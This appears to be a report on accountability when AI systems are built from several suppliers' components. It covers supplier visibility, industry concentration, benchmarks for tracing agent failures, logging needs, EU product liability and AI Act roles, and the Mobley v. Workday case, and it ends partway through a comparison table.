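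Later research reports similar problems. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions that it argues make accountability impossible, including shared roles inside organisations and supply chains between them. That claim is too strong, because although shared roles make it easier for people to avoid answering, a regulator or a customer can often insist that somebody does.

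### What suppliers can see

Engineers are often right that they cannot see how others will use their work. A clerk in a benefits office can ask colleagues down the corridor how they will use hers, but a company in an algorithmic supply chain generally knows little beyond which companies it deals with directly, and perhaps who deals with them. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a participant can see the accountability horizon.

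Universities have bought exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's face recognition. Assessing the risk to students requires knowledge of both the exams and how Amazon trained the recognition model. The university doesn't know about the training, and Amazon may know nothing about the exams. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no participant knows enough about both.

The chain can also change from one use to the next. If software detects a face in a video, it may call a second company's service to identify the person and a third company's to raise an alarm. Otherwise, neither company is involved, so nobody can be sure who took part until the result is known. Even a complete list might not show what each company contributed, because the components mix in a way that *AI Supply Chains* (2025) compares to a blended soup.

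Providers are partly responsible for how little they know about the use of their services. According to Cobbe and colleagues, they make few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend to do. Their contracts disclaim liability, like the software licences that Nissenbaum described, but also let them change or withdraw a service at any time. In the 1990s a software company usually couldn't see how its product was used after selling the disk. A company that runs its model on its own computers handles every request, so it has much less reason not to know how customers use it. Where the stakes are high and asking would be easy, failing to ask looks like the kind of negligence that, for Thompson, rules out ignorance as an excuse.

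Cobbe and colleagues suggest identity checks like those banks make, and ways to track data between companies. They admit that checking customers and monitoring for misuse would reveal only a step or two of the chain. A provider also has good reasons not to read everything its customers send, especially if it includes medical notes.

### Does concentration make the hands fewer?

If a few large companies supply most components, it might be easier to find someone to answer for the result. Cobbe and colleagues argued in 2023 that supply chains were consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In November 2026 Cen and colleagues published a map of the industry that allows a rough check of this claim. They started with 36 large model providers and ran monthly searches for news, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract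 the relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents. When they reviewed 50 of these relationships by hand, they confirmed 45 in full, could not verify four, and found a wrong detail in one.

The table covers established ties between companies, such as investments, partnerships and supply deals.

| Ties concerning | Companies | Share held by the top tenth of companies | Equivalent number of equal companies |
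|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

To calculate the last column, the researchers squared each company's share of the ties, added the squares and divided one by the total. Ten companies with a tenth of the ties each would score 10. Ties to the 740 companies in chips and computing are as concentrated as they would be among about 18 companies with equal shares. Dependence on Nvidia stands out in this group. The researchers divided the network into clusters of closely connected organisations. Nvidia had ties to 165 organisations outside its own cluster, while its nearest rival by this measure, AMD, had 48.

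These figures count reported ties, not sales, so a vague partnership can count as much as a contract for thousands of chips. The searches were in English and began with model providers, which makes those companies look more central than they otherwise might. Cen and colleagues think figures based on revenue would probably show even more concentration.

They also say that concentration is rising. The top tenth's share has broadly grown since a dip in 2023. But the equivalent number of equal companies has also grown, which by their definition means that ties are becoming more evenly spread. Both can happen when many small companies join a network, so the trend is less clear than the researchers suggest.

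A company that supplies chips or models with few substitutes cannot so easily excuse itself by saying that someone else would have supplied them. A large provider can also afford to test how its services work together, but its size lets it impose contracts that pass the risk to customers. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that nobody would close the responsibility gap without taking on the big technology companies and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

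A system built by fewer companies can still involve just as many people. Uber had put together nearly all of its driving system and AWS had designed all of its address software, yet in both cases the problem arose between parts of the company's own system. Meanwhile, the number of organisations that Cen and colleagues find in each three-month period keeps growing. Many of the newer ones may be buying models from the large providers and connecting them to other services, which involves more people at the end of the chain, where the harm occurs.

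The hospital's transcription, summarising and translation services might all run on the same company's model. That company would be better placed than three separate suppliers to discover a weakness affecting all three services. But it would still receive unrelated streams of requests from three customers, and nobody at the company would have the job of checking the finished letter unless the hospital or a regulator arranged it.

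## Can a failure be traced to the component that caused it?

If someone at the hospital does notice a mistake in a finished letter, engineers will want to know which of the three services caused it. A complete record of what each service received and returned would help, but would not always be enough to tell.

### Correcting one component at a time

An early experiment on this problem used a pipeline that wrote captions for photographs. A visual detector listed the objects and activities it recognised, from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A language model turned those words into 500 likely captions, without access to the photograph. A reranker then compared the captions with the photograph and picked the best match.

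Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, paid online workers to correct each component's output for 1,000 photographs. Workers added missing words to the detector's list and removed wrong ones. They removed badly written or nonsensical captions from the language model's output and chose the best caption from the reranker's top ten. The researchers then ran the rest of the pipeline on the corrected output and asked workers to judge the new captions.

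| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than improving the detector, which the system's designers had assumed would help most. The designers learned from this what to work on next, but not how many bad captions the reranker had caused, because a good choice at the last stage can make up for earlier mistakes.

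One caption, for example, mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score, the language model had built an odd sentence around the word, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score. A better output from any of the three might have kept the blender out of the caption.

Some corrections made captions worse. The detector wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed "computer", the language model produced a caption about a person, because it rated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely. Correcting only the activities the detector listed lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent.

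Other bad captions came from the design. One photograph showed a guitar, which the detector could not have listed because its vocabulary lacked the word. For 19.2 per cent of photographs, most workers found no suitable caption in the reranker's top ten, so reordering those ten could not have helped.

A full round of corrections and judging cost $1,850. The method works only if people can understand what the components pass to each other. People can understand words and captions, but not the long lists of numbers that some models exchange.

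### Replace, rerun and compare

Engineers can apply the same idea to a single failure. They call this counterfactual attribution because it depends on what would have happened if one thing had been different.

1. Take a run that failed, and keep everything that happened before the component acted.
2. Replace the component's output with a correct one.
3. Run the later components again.
4. If the failure disappears, count the original output as a cause.
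5. Put the original output back, and repeat the test for the next component.

Correcting a component's output and rerunning the system requires someone to know what the correct output would have been. Chance also affects the result, because a language model may answer differently each time. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by coding agents on tasks that the agents normally completed between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. If an agent succeeds half the time without a correction, one successful rerun is weak evidence that the correction worked. In eight reruns, such an agent would have about a one in seven chance of succeeding six or more times even if the correction did nothing.

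A failure is harder to trace when either of two errors would have been enough to cause it. Suppose a patient is allergic to penicillin. One service reads the patient's notes and lists allergies. Another checks each prescribed drug against that list and raises an alert if it finds a match. The first service misses the allergy, and the second has an out-of-date table that does not class the prescribed drug as a penicillin. No alert appears, and the patient takes the drug.

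The allergy is missing from the allergy list and the drug table is wrong, so if engineers correct only one of them, there is still no alert. The test therefore counts neither service's error as a cause. The NESS test counts both, but its answer for each error is only yes or no.

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a numerical measure of responsibility. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. For the missed allergy, k is 1 because correcting the allergy list produces the alert only if the drug table is also correct. The allergy service and the drug service therefore each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

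Each degree measures how close a cause came to making the difference by itself, so the degrees need not add up to 1. In the AWS outage, stopping either the late update or the clean-up would have kept DynamoDB's address in place, so each has a degree of 1. The degree falls as more components make the same kind of mistake. If a third service had also had an error that was enough to block the alert, each of the three would have a degree of 1/3, even though the first two had done nothing better. A company should not be able to reduce its blame by adding careless partners.

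Chockler and Halpern defined a separate measure for blame. An agent's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was.

### Dividing responsibility when outcomes are uncertain

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning to cases that involve chance. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and will crash if neither brakes. The first car has a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and the second has a 60 per cent chance if it brakes. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

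The method compares what happens when each car keeps to its choice or does its best to avoid a crash:

- If both keep going, the probability of a crash is 1.
- If only the second car brakes, the probability is 0.6.
- If only the first car brakes, the probability is 0.2.
- If both brake, the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

The first car's decision not to brake raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6 if the other car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it doesn't. These increases, 0.48 and 0.8, average 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The two shares total 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because that risk would have remained even if both had braked. Economists call this way of dividing a total the Shapley value.

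Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, these numbers add up to a total, and they separate the cars' choices from bad luck. But they don't show how many components needed to change. The method would give each service 1/2 in the allergy example, where engineers would have to correct both, and each program 1/2 in the AWS outage, where changing either would have been enough.

The calculation also grows quickly with the number of components, because an exact answer needs a result for every combination of them, which means 64 for a pipeline of six and more than a billion for a pipeline of 30. The second car gets a smaller number because it was less able to stop, whatever the reason. If its owner had neglected the brakes, most people would blame the owner more. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

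### Finding the fault in an agent's log

Correcting and rerunning every step is slow, so researchers have tried asking language models to find the fault by reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of language-model agents, which were trying to answer questions that often required searching the web or using files. An algorithm assembled all the systems except Magentic-One, which people designed. Magentic-One's 58 failed runs are much longer than the others, at up to 130 steps.

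For each run, three experts named the agent at fault and the step where it made the decisive error, meaning a mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. This took them about 84 hours of reading and discussion in total, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first answers.

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. The definition also allows later actions to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, the definition would put all the blame for the missing penicillin alert on the service that read the notes, because it acted first. *ReCast* (2026) defines a decisive error by running the system again from the corrected step, and by that definition neither service would be to blame.

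Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of prompting GPT-4o. Giving it the whole log worked best for finding the agent that caused the failure, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. Showing it the log one step at a time worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2 per cent of the time.

Methods improved considerably in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) first uses a language model to map which steps relied on information from earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps backwards and forwards. In one run, a web-browsing agent found a correct table of the year's most successful films. A second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in the table, so the system answered that two rankings had five films in common instead of six. The method correctly traced the error to the second agent.

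In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also traced how errors spread, and separately looked for agents stuck in a loop. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

Two other benchmarks help interpret these scores. Researchers planted errors in runs for Who&When Pro, while Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026) collected 220 naturally occurring failures for TraceElephant. Duan, Li and colleagues (*RecordRoute*, 2026) trained a small model on labelled failures and tested it on both benchmarks.

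| Failures | Source of result | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, all | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One only | Liao and colleagues | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One only | Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Who&When Pro (planted) | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
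| Who&When Pro (planted) | Duan and colleagues | – | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant (natural) | Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant (natural) | Duan and colleagues | – | 27.1% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for Magentic-One are consistent with a sample of only 28 runs, so their lead over Liao and colleagues in finding the step that caused the failure amounts to about one run. Chen and colleagues gave their method the correct answer to each task, which an engineer investigating a real failure may not have.

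The largest difference is between planted and natural errors. Duan and colleagues' method found the exact step in nine out of ten planted failures but in little more than a quarter of natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives one reason to distrust the high scores on planted errors. In one part of Who&When Pro, the agent's written reasoning stops after the planted error, so a rule that always picks the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7 per cent of the time, regardless of what the reasoning contains. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7 per cent, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

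For one real failure, a current method will probably identify the right agent but may well identify the wrong step. This is more useful to an engineer than to a patient who wants to know what went wrong with one letter. Even the weak methods of 2025 correctly identified which Magentic-One agent was most often at fault across many runs, and that may be all an engineer needs to decide what to repair.

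### Failures without a single location

These scores all assume that each failure has one correct answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to read 289 runs independently and mark every step that contributed to failure. All three agreed on only 16.2 per cent of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one expert. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, an expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will fault an early decision to write code, while another will accept that decision and blame a later step.

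In and colleagues conclude that many failures have several reasonable explanations. Their figures may overstate how many, because an expert marking every step of a long log will sometimes miss one. Chen and colleagues asked experts to name a single component and a single step, and the experts agreed fairly well before any discussion (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement).

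Benchmarks can also give different results because they follow different rules. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent fails to catch it. Under the rule in Who&When, the first agent made the decisive error because its mistake came earlier. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) likewise separates the origin of a failure, where the run first went wrong, from the decisive step, where a correction would have prevented the failure.

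Some failures are the fault of more than one component. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a benchmark with combined faults in a medical rehabilitation system and a trading system, and counts an answer as correct only if it names exactly the components at fault. A correct answer may even have to name a component that did nothing wrong. Engineers could prevent the mistake between the two services that used different orders for day and month by changing either service, so whichever one they changed would look like the cause.

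### From the cause to a person

Papers on these benchmarks often call the agent that made the decisive error the "responsible agent". This is responsibility only in the causal sense. Suppose the log confirms that the hospital's transcription service wrote "fifty milligrams" when the doctor said "fifteen". If the supplier had been open about its error rate, it may still have a good excuse, and the better candidate for blame is whoever decided that letters containing doses could go out unchecked.

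That person will not appear in the log, because a run's log starts only when the run does. The car's records in Tempe, for instance, could not show who had decided to remove the second operator. Similarly, the log for the missing guitar would show an incomplete list of words, but not who chose the vocabulary or whether 1,000 words was a sensible limit.

Rules for attribution can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Chen and colleagues blame a checker who misses an error, which is reasonable if the check was feasible. But if a doctor has two minutes for each letter, this rule would make the doctor what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over. Before using the rule, someone has to decide what the doctor could fairly be expected to catch, and they cannot determine that from the log.

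Tracing is still worth the effort. It can clear a supplier whose output was correct, and it tells investigators whose decisions to examine.

### What the logs would have to record

Many logs contain only each component's outputs. Chen and colleagues found that at least 21 per cent of the failures in the Who&When dataset could not be reliably attributed from outputs alone. In their own tests, adding each agent's inputs and a description of the system raised the accuracy of identifying the exact step that caused the failure from 17 to 30 per cent.

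A log that lets engineers repeat a decision may not let them judge it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that a fraud model scores at 0.72. The bank reviews payments that score 0.75 or more, so this one goes through, but it later proves fraudulent. The score and the threshold are enough to repeat the decision, but to judge it, an investigator also needs to know whether 0.75 was a suitable threshold for that kind of payment.

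For the hospital's letters, the three suppliers and the hospital would need to record:

- everything each service received, including its instructions, as well as what it returned;
- the exact version of each model and of any rule or threshold applied to its output;
- a shared case number and accurate times, so that investigators can join the companies' logs;
- any other service or tool that a component used, and what came back;
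- warnings, confidence scores and changes made by staff, including warnings that nobody acted on;
- what each supplier had disclosed about its service's limits, and which checks the hospital had agreed to carry out.

The last item is the most useful for assigning blame, because it shows who knew about a risk and who had promised to deal with it. The shared case number helps most with tracing faults between services. Solozobov argues that evidence goes missing where systems meet if they keep logs in different formats and for different lengths of time. That argument rests on analysis rather than a test of real systems, but it fits the mistakes in dates and definitions that arise between suppliers.

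Full logging of medical notes is risky because every copy could leak. Each company could instead keep its own records and share only a hash, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if anyone alters it. In a dispute, the companies could use the hashes to show that their copies matched, although investigators would still need access to the text itself.

Who can require all this depends on who controls the system. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems whose members accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Uber could have imposed one log on its whole pipeline. The hospital has to write logging into three contracts before anything goes wrong. Otherwise, it depends on whether a court can order the suppliers to hand over whatever records they kept. If an agent deals with strangers on the open internet, there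 may be no contract that could require logging.

To let investigators rerun a failure, suppliers would also have to keep old versions of their models. This would be expensive, and the benefit may be modest. In Chen and colleagues' tests, being able to rerun the system raised the accuracy of finding the step only from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, a much smaller gain than full inputs gave.

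## Who answers in law for a result that several suppliers produced?

Suppose a doctor dictates a prescription for 15 milligrams of a drug every second day. One company's transcription service writes "fifty". A second company's service shortens the transcript into a letter and makes no mistakes. A third company's service translates the letter for the patient but changes "every second day" to "every day". A fourth company, the integrator, combined the three services and sold the hospital the finished letter system under its own name. The patient takes nearly seven times the intended amount, becomes seriously ill, and loses €90,000 in earnings and care costs.

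If the patient sues for negligence, the court will look for fault, as prosecutors did after the Tempe crash. The patient must show who was careless, and each of the four companies can blame the others. From 9 December 2026, European Union law offers a stronger claim that does not depend on fault.

### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturers took all reasonable care. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software as a product. The law's recitals, introductory notes that help courts interpret it, appear in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). They treat software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and they count a company that develops an AI system as a manufacturer.

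The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older ones. Many AI systems already in use will probably come under the new rules gradually, because a substantial change to a system, including one caused by continued learning, counts as a new release.

EU countries must write a directive into their own laws, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill. Until a country acts, a patient there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company.

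### Which of the four companies is liable?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. A transcription service that is right in 98 per cent of cases may meet its specification and still be defective, if it is less safe than people can expect of software that writes down doses. But a court might decide that some mishearing is unavoidable, and that the defect was the lack of a dose check in the finished system. No court has applied the new rules yet, so it is hard to predict how often judges will find a component defective because of one error.

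The integrator is liable in either case. A product's manufacturer is liable for its own design and for any defective component that it built in or allowed someone else to add. A company that puts its name on a product also counts as its manufacturer, so the integrator could not avoid liability by paying another firm to do the work.

The maker of a component is also liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. If the court finds both the transcription and the translation defective, the patient can claim from the companies that supplied them and from the integrator. The company that shortened the letter owes nothing, because its service worked. The hospital did not make the system, but the patient might still sue it for negligence under national law.

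Now suppose that every component worked, but two of them used different date formats, so the prescription ended a month early. Neither component is clearly defective by itself, but the letter system is. Even if a court found one of the components defective, its maker could escape liability by proving that the defect in the whole system came from the integrator's design or instructions. The patient could still claim from the integrator.

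The directive therefore makes the integrator liable for the harm, even when every supplier's component did its task, because the integrator made and sold the whole system. This liability does not depend on what the integrator's engineers knew.

The recitals also state that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so a manufacturer cannot use its product's learning as an excuse. This closes much of Matthias's responsibility gap for compensation, but it would not help the company in his lift example, because that company lost only money.

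One defence does resemble a responsibility void. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge anyone could have consulted, so a company's own ignorance is no excuse. The defence would fail for the two date formats, because a simple test would have exposed the problem. It might succeed for an interaction between models that no known test could reveal. However, countries may abolish the defence for particular kinds of product.

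### When nobody sold the whole

If the hospital had bought the three services and connected them itself, there would be no fourth company to sue. The hospital might then be the manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A public hospital might also be one, since the recitals extend the rules to products made for publicly funded services.

An orchestrator that lets customers choose their own services is a harder case. A manufacturer is liable for another supplier's component only if it authorised or consented to the connection. Making a connection technically possible, or recommending certain brands, is not consent. But the European Union's recitals describe a smart television whose maker advertises a video application as included. The maker is liable for defects in the application even if the owner has to download it from another company's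 website.

An orchestrator that picks services from a large market while it runs falls somewhere between these cases. A court might hold that its maker consented to every service the software could choose. If it did not, the patient would have to find a defective service, or argue that the orchestrator itself was unsafe because it used combinations nobody had tested.

The rules are clearer for free software. A volunteer who publishes a free, open-source component outside any business is not liable for it, but a company that builds the component into a commercial product is.

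### Proving the claim

The patient must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but the companies hold most of the evidence. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require a company to present technical records in an understandable form.

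In certain situations, the court must presume part of the case unless the defendant proves otherwise:

- The product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The defect caused the damage if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
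- Either point, or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the patient shows that the point in question is likely.

Under the last of these, a patient does not have to explain how an AI system works. This matters because current tracing methods often miss the exact step that caused a failure.

A claim against the integrator needs much less tracing. The patient has to show that the letter system as a whole was defective, and a letter that gives the dose as 50 milligrams every day when the doctor dictated 15 every second day is strong evidence of that. The patient needs to show which service made which mistake only when claiming from the component makers. But if the patient sues the integrator alone, the court may be unable to demand records from companies outside the case, because the directive leaves that power to national law.

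### Dividing a loss of €90,000

Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can claim the whole amount from any one of them. That company can then ask the others to contribute.

Suppose the court finds the integrator, the transcription company and the translation company liable, and national law gives each an equal share of €30,000. The transcription company is insolvent and pays nothing. The table compares the result if each company owes only its own share with three possible results if liability is joint and several and the patient claims everything from the integrator.

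| Rule | Patient receives | Integrator's final cost | Translation company's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | €60,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Joint and several; the integrator bears the missing share | €90,000 | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| Joint and several; the solvent companies split the missing share | €90,000 | €45,000 | €45,000 |
| Joint and several; the integrator has given up its claim against the translation company | €90,000 | €90,000 | €0 |

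Under joint and several liability, the other companies, not the patient, bear the risk that one company is insolvent, and national law decides how they share it. The outcome in the last row is possible because an integrator may agree in advance not to seek a contribution from a small software supplier. Such an agreement does not bind the patient, who could still claim the full €90,000 from the translation company.

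If the integrator were the insolvent company, the patient could likewise recover everything from the translation company, but only because the translation was defective. If the harm came from the two date formats and the integrator had no money, the patient might have nobody to claim from, because neither component maker would be liable. The directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for such cases but does not require them to, and it does not require integrators to buy insurance. Patients are therefore most exposed when a small company connects services from much larger ones and the fault lies in the connection.

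*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* objects to placing the full burden of regulation on one party in an AI supply chain, because that party would have to answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. The paper would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, while giving developers and integrators duties that match what they know and can prevent. This is a reasonable way to divide duties, but it would be a poor basis for a patient's claim, since the patient would have to establish what each company knew. Under joint and several liability, the patient would not have to establish this, and the companies would argue about it among themselves.

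### What the directive does not cover

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used only for work, and the loss of private data. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability towards an injured person. For these harms, the directive removes the barrier Nissenbaum called "ownership without liability".

The directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy, or financial loss without an injury or other covered damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the protection for injured people with JPMorgan's policy of leaving customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. The directive would not help those customers recover their losses.

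Victims of excluded harms can still use other laws, but often have to prove fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but later withdrew it. In October 2026, Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported later that month that lawmakers are divided over whether to bring such rules back.

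### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent harm, and it gives companies duties based on their role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. Companies that develop general-purpose models have separate duties.

Most duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas. Software that selects job applicants generally qualifies, but software that only transcribes, shortens and translates letters may not, even though a mistake could injure a patient.

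Suppose a company combines a CV reader, a skills test and a ranking model from three suppliers, and sells the result as a hiring system under its own name. The company is the provider, and an employer that uses the system is the deployer. The provider must make sure the whole system meets the Act's requirements, which include managing risks and achieving suitable accuracy.

A company can also become the provider of a system that someone else made. Under Article 25, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, this happens when the company puts its name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also happens when the company makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose, for example by turning a general office assistant into a tool for ranking applicants.

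The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, requires that the original provider then give the new provider technical documents, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to do this if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. The hospital in earlier examples needed three contracts to get usable logs, and the Act makes contracts of this kind mandatory for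 high-risk systems.

That duty does not apply yet, because the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Duties to tell people about certain uses of AI were not delayed and began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

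### Do the roles cover the whole chain?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the roles defined in the EU AI Act do not fit systems in which many companies share control. An agent may depend on a search service, a payment service or other tools from outside companies. The makers of these tools are usually not providers of general-purpose models or AI systems, so the Act reaches them mainly through their contracts with the provider of a high-risk system. The EU's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but nobody has to use them.

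Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that companies will know enough to carry out their duties. A model's developer cannot foresee every risk that will appear once another company gives the model tools and permissions, yet the Act relies on providers and deployers being able to manage risks using what earlier suppliers disclose. Since no company sees the whole chain, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool what companies already report.

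Their argument is stronger about information than about ownership. The provider of a high-risk system must make the whole system comply, even if a toolmaker has no duties. If the provider cannot get the information it needs, it can choose another tool or not sell the system. The gap is more serious for systems that are not high-risk, where the Act may require very little of anyone.

The Act also gives victims no right to compensation, even when it makes one company responsible for a system. Authorities can fine a provider or order it to withdraw a system, but individuals cannot sue under the Act. Enforcement therefore depends on the capacity of regulators. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, and only some of them worked on enforcing the rules.

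The Act can still help an injured person indirectly. Once its high-risk rules apply, breaking a rule meant to prevent the injury can lead a court to presume that the product was defective. The European Union's recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging. This presumption would give companies a financial reason to keep the records that investigators need.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

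In the United States, a lawsuit may show whether a company that supplies screening software can be held liable for discrimination alongside the employers that use it. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software, in 2023, claiming that its tools disadvantaged applicants because of their race, age or disability. The case relies mainly on disparate impact, a kind of discrimination in which a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

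Federal discrimination laws apply chiefly to employers, and Workday did not offer the jobs. But the laws count an employer's agent, someone who acts on the employer's behalf, as an employer. In July 2024, the court rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claim that it acted as the employers' agent, the law firm Seyfarth reported.

The judge accepted this argument because Workday's customers had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to its software. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* says the ruling depended heavily on how much of the decision the software made. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the ruling was also partly an attempt to avoid loopholes in liability. If employers could delegate rejections to a company the law did not cover, rejected applicants might find it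 harder to hold anyone liable.

The agent theory assigns legal responsibility by role, so a vendor is responsible when it does part of the employer's job. The employer can still be liable for the same decision. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

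The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone or whether it was in fact an agent. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective action over age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have done so. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, mostly refused another request to dismiss claims.

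On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to reject wider groups of plaintiffs, which it says could include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the collective. Mills gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027.

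Workday is using the problem of many hands as an argument against a group lawsuit. The argument has some merit, because a feature that one employer never switched on cannot have harmed that employer's applicants. But if every applicant has to sue alone, few will have the money or the evidence to do so, and Workday might rarely have to answer in court for any harm it is liable for.

The agent theory may also leave out suppliers further back in the chain. If a vendor builds its screening tool on another company's language model, the employer has delegated decisions to the vendor, not to the model's developer.

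Discrimination law deals reasonably well with tests that are fair separately but unfair together, like the coding and writing tests described earlier. Applicants normally have to identify the particular practice that caused a disparity, and here they could point to the employer's rule that everyone must pass both tests. If the parts of a selection process cannot be separated for analysis, the Civil Rights Act lets applicants challenge the whole process. The employer would then have to justify the combination.

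### Harms that nobody has to compensate

The table applies these laws to four harms caused by pipelines. An owner under the AI Act has duties to a regulator but does not owe the victim compensation.

| Harm | EU product liability | EU AI Act | US employment discrimination law |
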